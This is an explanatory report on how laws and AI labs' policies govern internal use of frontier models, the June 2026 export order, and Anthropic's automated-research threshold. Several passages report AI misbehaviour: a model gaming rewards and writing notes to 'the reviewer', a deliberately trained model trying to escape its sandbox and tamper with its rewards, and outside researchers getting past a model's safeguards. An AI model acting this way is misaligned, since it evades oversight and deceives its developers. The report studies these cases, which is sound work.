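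- The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.
- It must also cover how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally".
- Reports of safety incidents must state whether internal use was involved.
- The company must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal risk, normally every three months.

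The review before extensive internal use comes closest to an internal gate in either law. It could delay that use for as long as the review takes. But neither law sets a standard the model must meet, so a company can review an alarming result and go ahead. The laws also don't define "extensively", which might refer to how many hours staff use a model, how closely they connect it to other systems, or how much they rely on its work. Google DeepMind's phrase "large-scale" internal deployment is similarly open to interpretation.

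New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and approved amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

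New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. This is formally a condition on development, but a company can meet it by filing the document, without showing that the model is safe. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

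The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It might use them to define extensive internal use, which would make that provision harder to avoid.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2025. The Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet those duties. Signatories must assess and reduce the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must also re-evaluate a model after certain changes, such as changes to the computing power used to train or run it or to the tools it can use.

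The Code leaves companies to define their own risk levels and criteria for acceptable risk, so its strictness, as in California, depends on what each company wrote. It could delay training or internal use if a company found that a model failed those criteria.

The European rules may cover a model that never leaves its developer, but this is legally untested. The Act covers AI *systems* that a company puts into service for its "own use", while the relevant article on general-purpose *models* mentions only placing them on the market. But under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, a model counts as being on the market once its maker has built it into a system and put that system into service. Kwon and Casper think most serious internal use would qualify, because staff usually connect the model to tools and to the company's code.

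The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper interpret this exemption as excluding companies that use AI to speed up work on their commercial models.

Even so, they expect European regulators to learn little about purely internal models. A company must produce a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. Until then, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety processes and notice of serious incidents. But if internal use can count as placing a model on the market, the detailed report would seem to be due for internal models too.

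| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Published July 10, 2025; the underlying duties began August 2, 2025 |
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary every three months | None on a fixed schedule; new evaluations after certain changes |
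| Condition before training | None | Filing a disclosure statement | The company's own criteria for acceptable risk |
| Condition before internal use | A review before extensive use, with no required result | The same, plus the disclosure statement | The company's own criteria for acceptable risk |

### What regulators can't see

Most product rules assume that a company finishes a product, has it checked and then sells it, but internal models don't follow that order. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily through February while connecting it to more tools. By March the system may be able to do far more, but the company owes no new disclosure if its own criteria treat each change as minor. The next quarterly summary may mention the result, but by then staff will have used the system for weeks.

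Anthropic's own 30-day rule works better for gradual change, but the company still decides when small improvements have added up to a significant increase in risk.

Regulators also have trouble knowing what to ask about a model that only employees use, because no customers complain about it, no outside researchers test it and no journalists write about it. The summaries that California and New York require contain a company's conclusions rather than its test data, and neither law provides an independent way to check them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site.

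That leaves employees as the main source of independent information. SB 53 protects employees who report concerns if they are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The RAISE Act has no such protection. California's lawmakers also removed contractors from the protected group, which is significant given how many contractors used Anthropic's models without its biological filters.

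The remedies that Kwon and Casper discuss would affect the speed of research to different degrees. Asking for evaluation data with each summary would mostly add paperwork. Regulators could instead base a company's duties on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work, but they would struggle to verify the company's description. A rule that applies once the total computing power used to run a model passes a set threshold would be easier to check, but it might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

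One proposed option for enforcement would forbid a company to release models until it complied with the rules on internal use. Breaking those rules would then put the company's revenue at risk. This might slow internal work more than a $1 million fine would, but only if someone detected the violation.

### The June 2026 export order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic withdrew both three days later.

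Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Amazon alerted the White House on the evening of June 11, and by the next day at least five other companies had called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a license for anyone outside the United States, or any foreign national inside it, to use either version, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

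Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out all customers. The company called the order a misunderstanding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after about 19 days.

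In his letter, Lutnick said the government was acting because military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. He relied on a 2018 export law. An expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said the department had never used the law this way. Other experts doubted that the department had the authority, because foreign customers use these models remotely and don't receive a copy.

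Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign staff, so internal use stopped for some employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the legal basis is "deemed export". Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as exporting it, even if both the person and the computer are in the United States.

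Many of Anthropic's foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs, and Axios reported that the order affected the company immediately. The ban on their use of Mythos 5 lasted two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The order did not forbid American citizens on the staff to use either model, but Anthropic didn't say in its statement whether they continued to.

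The effect on research was probably small. The order concerned access to two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training others. Staff could still use the company's older models. Even if all its researchers had lost a model that made them 1.5 times as fast, they would have lost less than five days of progress over a 14-day wait, according to the formula given earlier.

The order still restricted internal use, though unintentionally and not because of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. Anthropic had judged its safeguards good enough for a public release. Officials disagreed and acted under a law that treats a foreign researcher at Anthropic much like a foreign customer.

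Washington's other measures that month concerned release. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary process in which the government may examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that later in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request. The process was formally voluntary, but one person familiar with the June 12 order told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

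Pressure of this kind can still draw resources away from research. After the order, Anthropic promised the government dedicated technical staff and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and joint work. In the month before the launch, it had already doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. Anthropic gave no figures for the staff or computing power, so the effect on its research could be anything from trivial to serious.

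### Federal power inside the companies

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the federal government obtain much more information than the state laws require. The Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights for evaluation. A company that trained a very large model purely to automate its own research might have to take part, depending on whether a court counted that research as use in interstate or foreign commerce.

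The bill's power to block is narrower. It would bar a developer that hadn't complied from deploying a model, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. In Kwon and Casper's reading, this leaves the government no way to enforce the bill against a model kept inside the company. The department would also have to know that such a model existed before it could ask for it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

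Amodei has asked for legislation that would go further and set conditions on training as well as deployment. Such a law could impose the kind of conditions that Anthropic's own policy did until February 2026, and the company could not repeal them.

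## How the threshold for automated AI research has been applied

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. This threshold bears most directly on work inside the company, but the policy did not require any of that work to stop. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, without claiming that current models had already done enough. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold.

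Both statements can be true, because the threshold no longer describes only what a single model can do. Anthropic has changed the threshold's definition several times since 2024.

### What the threshold has meant

Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a checkpoint, which triggers more testing but not automatically stronger safeguards. The company had decided that those abilities, at the level it first described, did not need ASL-3 protection. In the same revision, it added a threshold for systems that could significantly advance AI development, because such systems might improve AI faster than the company could test for new dangers.

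| Version | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower threshold: a model can fully automate entry-level AI research. Higher threshold: a model can dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, with the explanation that it means progress in overall capabilities |
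| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further |

Anthropic made the April change after readers pointed out that the February wording could mean either that AI doubled the rate at which models improve or that it doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it meant the first.

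Under the July version, progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic may count a doubling that it expects as well as one it has already observed.

July's revision also settled a case that had come up in discussion by specifying that the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown in research. Suppose new ideas become harder to find, and the pace of progress would halve without AI tools, but the tools keep it steady. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic argues that the two effects might keep canceling out, so there would be no particular reason to expect progress to take off. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic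 recursive self-improvement", and admits that this has been hard to turn into a usable test.

### Why faster researchers need not mean equally faster progress

The April clarification made a large practical difference, because AI can double researchers' speed without coming close to doubling progress. In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together make a ninefold improvement. Doubling that progress would take four triplings in a year instead of two, or an 81-fold improvement.

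If computing power still triples only once, better algorithms have to supply the other three triplings, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast as before. In a simple model like Tadepalli's, but with equal weights for labor and computing power, the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple it.

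| Researchers' speed (without AI = 1) | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

With Tadepalli's own weights, researchers would need to be about 7.4 times as fast rather than nine.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does a similar calculation and gets a range of four to nine. Cotra works at METR but was writing in her own name. She thinks the figure needed by late 2026 was closer to ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. Anthropic staff have informally estimated their own speedup at about twelve. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her estimate, which she stresses is very uncertain.

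Counting code would also be misleading. Thomas Kwa points out that faster coding can raise output only up to a limit if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. For example, if coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can speed up the other half, a model that writes all the code instantly will at most double the researcher's output.

### The evidence from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the lower of the two 2025 thresholds was still in force. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to identify the most immediate risks from a model with goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model,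 as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore did much of what the threshold would have required without deciding that the model had crossed it. METR reviewed the report with access to an unredacted version, and Anthropic sent METR a revised draft on March 3.

Anthropic also asked its staff how much the models helped them. Among heavy users of one model, the median estimate was twice their normal output and the mean was more than three times. In an earlier METR experiment, people tended to overestimate how much AI sped up their own work. Even if the median was right, doubled output would mean only about a fifth more progress under the simple model above.

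In its first risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Opus 4.6 or a less capable model was very low. METR disagreed with the argument in a May review and considered the staff survey weak evidence. The updated review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covers changes that Anthropic planned to make. METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, though the risk may have been very low all the same.

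By August, Anthropic's most concrete tests could no longer distinguish a better model from a worse one, but an internal benchmark of 449 research problems still could. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, a large gap for models only about a month of progress apart on Anthropic's general capability index. However, the threshold concerns how much faster the whole company is progressing, which scores on set problems don't measure.

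Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, and AI had made research there significantly faster, though not twice as fast. Anthropic was fairly confident that the acceleration it saw in 2025 had causes other than AI, but it believed that AI had become a key reason the faster pace had continued. The distinction matters because, under the July definition, a fast period without much help from AI can become part of the baseline that later progress has to double.

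Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, that the model remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". It still rated the risk from automated research as low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that later that month, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

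### METR's review in November

On November 5, METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research and a broader assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. For both, it had far more access than for its October review of the misalignment section. METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says it saw data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, computing power in each area, test scores for internal models, analyses of the speedup from AI, and forecasts for a future model, and that it interviewed staff.

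METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to warn of danger before it becomes severe.

METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and it thought the public version understated the acceleration. Still, according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July. Given how uncertain the measurements are, 1.97 is practically the same as two. METR's broader assessment also estimated a factor of about two for the year from October 2025, with a range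 from roughly 1.3, well below the threshold, to 3, well above it.

Besides the numerical test, the definition requires that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to still faster progress. METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra, who had not seen the confidential material, concluded from METR's findings and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

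Readers can check little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of what makes research faster would help rivals speed up their own, but it also means that outsiders are least likely to see the strongest evidence.

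Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including unreleased internal models raises the estimated acceleration to about 1.9.

### What happens after the threshold is crossed

Under version 2.2 of the policy, crossing the threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause training if its security fell short. Anthropic has since removed that pledge, and crossing the threshold now mainly requires the company to do and report on safety work.

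By November, Anthropic had launched the security research that the policy lists and met the goal for testing its own filters. It also plans to keep centralized records of AI development and systematically test its models' alignment. It is to report its progress on all of these, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

Crossing the threshold makes a delay mandatory only if Anthropic also has a clear lead, or strong evidence that its rivals can contain the risk. A clear lead would be hard to show while the American frontier companies are so closely matched.

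Three weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced the delay to pretraining and the 14-day waiting period, though crossing the threshold required neither. In the filing, the company had said only that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold would imply and would publish more.

It is unclear whether crossing the threshold has made an outside review compulsory. The rule on heavily redacted risk reports applies only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. But the November determination concerned the company's overall pace and models it expected to build, and Anthropic had just decided that Mythos 5.2 didn't meet the threshold. Anthropic could follow the wording and wait for a particular model to qualify, though that would be a strange way to treat a warning based on expectations.

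The same rule did not require METR's November review, because Anthropic had concluded in August that it had not crossed the threshold. The review, which Anthropic would have skipped under a stricter reading of the policy, found that this conclusion might have been wrong.

Google DeepMind's review before large-scale internal use is a firmer condition, though it doesn't require the company to withhold a model until a particular safeguard is ready. OpenAI's framework also covers AI self-improvement, so its rule on Critical models applies here. Of the three companies, OpenAI therefore has the condition most able to stop research at this threshold.

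### Learning from use, or moving the line

Critics of responsible scaling policies have long suspected that companies will move a threshold when their models get close to it. Zvi Mowshowitz expects a lab to change a threshold that it has crossed without visible harm. He was harsher about the system card for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the heading of the section on automated research begins "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

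The timing of several revisions supports the suspicion. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that it could barely rule out the lower of its two research thresholds, which was automating the work of a junior researcher. Two weeks later it issued a policy with a single, much higher threshold, which was replacing the entire research staff or doubling the pace of progress. The July revision, which excluded cases where AI merely offsets a slowdown, took effect one week before Anthropic assessed its models for the August report.

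In an earlier change that fits the same pattern, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to cover fewer insiders on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. This amendment affected the schedule only if Anthropic could not have met the older standard by May 22, in which case it avoided a delay. For the research threshold, Anthropic explained that the danger generally came from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, so protection against stolen weights was not relevant. This reason is sensible, but Anthropic could have given it months earlier.

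Anthropic can make a good case that it was learning. It published its reasons for each change, and the questions it faced are difficult. The February wording was ambiguous, and "AI progress" more naturally describes what models can do than how productive their makers are. The policy also still reflects the concern behind the lower threshold. Version 3.4 has a separate threshold for misaligned models that could sabotage important work, and Anthropic assesses that danger in each risk report. Some parts of the current definition even make the threshold easier to cross, since Anthropic needs only to expect a doubling and to find it plausible that AI is the cause.

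Acting on an expectation is especially useful because direct measurements arrive late. In its original stock-market filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later it added that this had already happened. A company that waited for proof of a doubling could spend months building its next models at the faster pace before its threshold had any effect. But forecasts can be wrong. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

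The November determination is the best evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, because Anthropic declared the threshold met when it could have cited the uncertain measurements or revised the definition again. But by then the declaration had much smaller consequences for the company than it would have had a year earlier. Through all these revisions, Anthropic had kept a threshold for dramatic acceleration but removed the duty to stop training if its security fell short. The later disputes over what counts as a doubling therefore had little effect on whether its research could continue.

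## Evidence on whether development has slowed

AI models improved faster in 2026 than in earlier years, although the leading American developers all had responsible scaling policies by then. The companies held back some internal work that year, but in nearly every known case managers chose to do so without a policy clause requiring it. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra is the clear exception. Forecasters who have modeled Anthropic's newest measures expect them to delay the main milestones by a few days to about five weeks.

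### How fast capabilities have grown

METR tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. To estimate it, METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that shows how a model's success rate falls as the human time rises, and finds the point where the curve reaches 50 percent.

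In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The first dataset from METR (2026) had shown a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so recent growth is almost twice as fast.

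The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time might also change if METR had assigned its stronger testers to the harder tasks, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test for. The longest tasks are also the least well measured. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

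Doubling an AI system's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

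The tasks also represent only some kinds of work. Developers can train a model very effectively on problems whose answers a computer can check, but much of AI research isn't like that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment from the November update. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it looked for acceleration across several measures of capability. Progress had sped up on three, which were mostly about programming and mathematics. It had not sped up on WeirdML V2, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

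Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. He compared data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI with horizons he extrapolated from METR's chart, using an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent. For the best model available on September 1, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours. The central estimates for internal work implied horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are shorter by factors of 133 and 177. Part of the gap comes from comparing the best model anywhere with the models the two companies were using, and the ratios fell to 33 and 41 when Naam matched the models. He also answers critics who suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead or that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even if these objections explain much of the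 gap, a ratio of 33 is hard to explain completely, which is a reason not to treat METR's horizons as a measure of how much research AI can do unaided.

Google DeepMind has reported less acceleration than METR's chart shows. In October 2026 it found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported. Both statements can be true if AI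 now does a larger share of the work needed to maintain the same pace.

### What a slowdown would look like on the chart

The policies could have slowed development even though progress was fast, because METR's chart shows only the combined effect of everything that speeds models up or holds them back. For example, more computing power and better AI tools alone might have shortened the doubling time to 3.2 months, and the policies might have lengthened it to the 3.6 months that METR measured. In that case, the policies would have reduced the rate of growth by about a ninth.

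A single delay would be almost impossible to detect. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer that loses six weeks of progress ends up with a horizon about 23 percent shorter than it would have had. That difference is much smaller than the possible error in the horizons themselves, which could be off by a factor of 2.3. If every model arrived two months late, the trend line would shift two months to the right but keep its slope, so the doubling time wouldn't change. The line would flatten only if each delay were longer than the last.

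The chart can also show a slowdown when research has not slowed, because METR plots each model at its release date. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for more than four months while the public had no access, and a model held back that long appears on the chart more than one doubling time late. Model 2, which Anthropic never meant to release, would not appear on a chart of public models.

Comparing Anthropic with its own past doesn't show how quickly it would develop AI without a responsible scaling policy, because it had one both in the faster period since October 2025 and in METR's baseline period, which Mowshowitz gives as March 2024 to October 2025. During the faster period, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training, but this is unlikely to have freed up much research because the company had reported no pause under the pledge. METR also cautions that much of the evidence behind its estimate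 had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about how to combine it.

Google's steady rate is no easier to interpret. Google DeepMind has the firmest written condition on internal use of the three leading companies, but it attributed its progress to computing power, investment and the continued need for human direction.

### Internal work that companies held back

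Decisions to stop or postpone specific work are better evidence than the trend, because each one changed an existing plan. These are the known cases from 2026.

| Company | What had to wait | How long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, which went back to an earlier checkpoint | Three days of training discarded | Management's choice, after the model learned to game its rewards |
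| Anthropic | Use of early Mythos by staff across the company | 24 hours | Management's choice, for an alignment review |
| Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month | Management's choice, to repair them |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | Management's choice, after the Hugging Face break-in; the Astra findings also influenced the wider slowdown |
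| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development | Not stated | The policy's condition on Critical models |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | Management's choice, after models got into real systems |
| Anthropic | Full internal deployment of a frontier model | Not stated | Management's choice, while testing continued |
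| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Management's choice, to improve security and alignment |
| Anthropic | Capability research with each new frontier model | 14 days per model | Management's choice, as an experiment |

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower than some news reports suggested. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company paused only the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. These are practice settings in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, and a training run uses a great many of them. During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to break out of an environment, taking care not to reward the model for evading the new monitoring. By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review and others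 an improved classifier. Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own.

No clause in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy required the pause. Anthropic presented it as a response to the incidents, and described pacing inside a company as "a series of decisions that prioritize safety over speed". That fairly describes good management, but outsiders can't use it to predict when the company will stop next.

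The earlier cases are known only because Anthropic described them in the same post. In February, its staff noticed Mythos Preview addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the environments and trained again. By April, its teams were producing environments faster than anyone could vet them, and it froze all changes for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using and required each repaired one to pass a new review before being used in another training run. Training could continue during the freeze in environments that already worked.

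Repairs like these may not slow development in the end. A model that learns to cheat on its tasks is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. To see how much worse, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it tampered with its own rewards. A developer that prevents this may recover much of the lost month by not having to retrain later.

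Anthropic's releases show no clear sign of the summer pause either. It launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9 and published the system card for their successors 12 weeks later, on September 1, the day after it described the pause. The card for Mythos 5.2 followed about 10 weeks after that, on November 9. This is weak evidence, because the September models may have finished training before the pause began, and Anthropic might have released Mythos 5.2 sooner without the pause.

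The pretraining delay is the largest single postponement any company has announced, and Anthropic's policy didn't require it. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying "we undertook it proactively". Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had declared that its threshold for automated research had been met. The policy's promise to consider a pause may have played a part, but Amodei did not present the delay that way.

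Anthropic has moved staff away from capability work at least twice. In April it redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning, and most had done so by early summer. The product engineers were not building models, so moving them mainly delayed new customer features. The move Amodei announced in November is more relevant to the pace of research because it took more than 100 people from the teams that Rojas describes as "dedicated to pushing the frontier". Management chose both moves, and the policy does not specify how many people may work on capabilities.

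Unlike the rest, the 14-day waiting period is a standing rule with a trigger and a fixed length. In the wording Häggström quotes, it begins "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff may presumably still use it for safety research or to write code for products. The rule is therefore looser than the one annawang proposes, which would forbid all internal use except safety testing. To make compliance checkable, that proposal would also have the developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an outside auditor, and the waiting period would run from the filing date. Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier and when its waiting period starts.

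### Estimates of the delay

The AI Futures Project has modeled how these measures would affect when much more capable AI arrives. Lifland reports results for the point when AI matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and for the point when it can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the project's most recent model of how quickly AI might take off, but measured the delay to superintelligence.

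| Measure | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 5 months | No estimate |

Lifland gives a single range for the 60- and 90-day waits, and the table shows its lower end for the 60-day wait. He estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

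That figure is so low because research continues during the six weeks and improves the large run when it starts. By the formula given earlier for the time lost to a wait, a lab would lose the same two and a half days if it went six weeks without a 6 percent improvement in research speed. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay.

The much shorter wait of 14 days delays development more because it applies repeatedly. Each improved model would have sped up the search for the next one, and the lab has to work without that help during each wait. The total delay can therefore be longer than the wait itself.

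The size of the total depends on how many steps the improvement comes in. Suppose that AI eventually makes research eight times as fast.

| How research becomes eight times as fast | Total delay with a 14-day wait | Total delay with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| One large jump | 12 days | 53 days |
| Three successive doublings | 21 days | 90 days |
| Many small improvements | 29 days | 125 days |

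With many small improvements, the lab is always working with a model as old as the wait, and the total approaches *w* × ln *S*, where *w* is the wait in days, *S* is the overall speedup and ln is the natural logarithm. This approximation overstates the loss if research speeds up greatly within a single wait, because a lab can't lose more than a day of progress per day. This is one reason why, in Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only about 3.4 times as much as a 14-day wait, despite being 4.3 times as long.

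The bottom row of the table happens to be close to the forecasters' results. Their model is far more detailed, and the factor of eight is only an example, but the table shows why later milestones are delayed by more. By the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work, it has sped up research more than when it first automated AI research, and the lab has lost more time. Superintelligence comes later still, which accounts for at least part of the difference between Lifland's 4 weeks and Gould and Bostock's 37 days.

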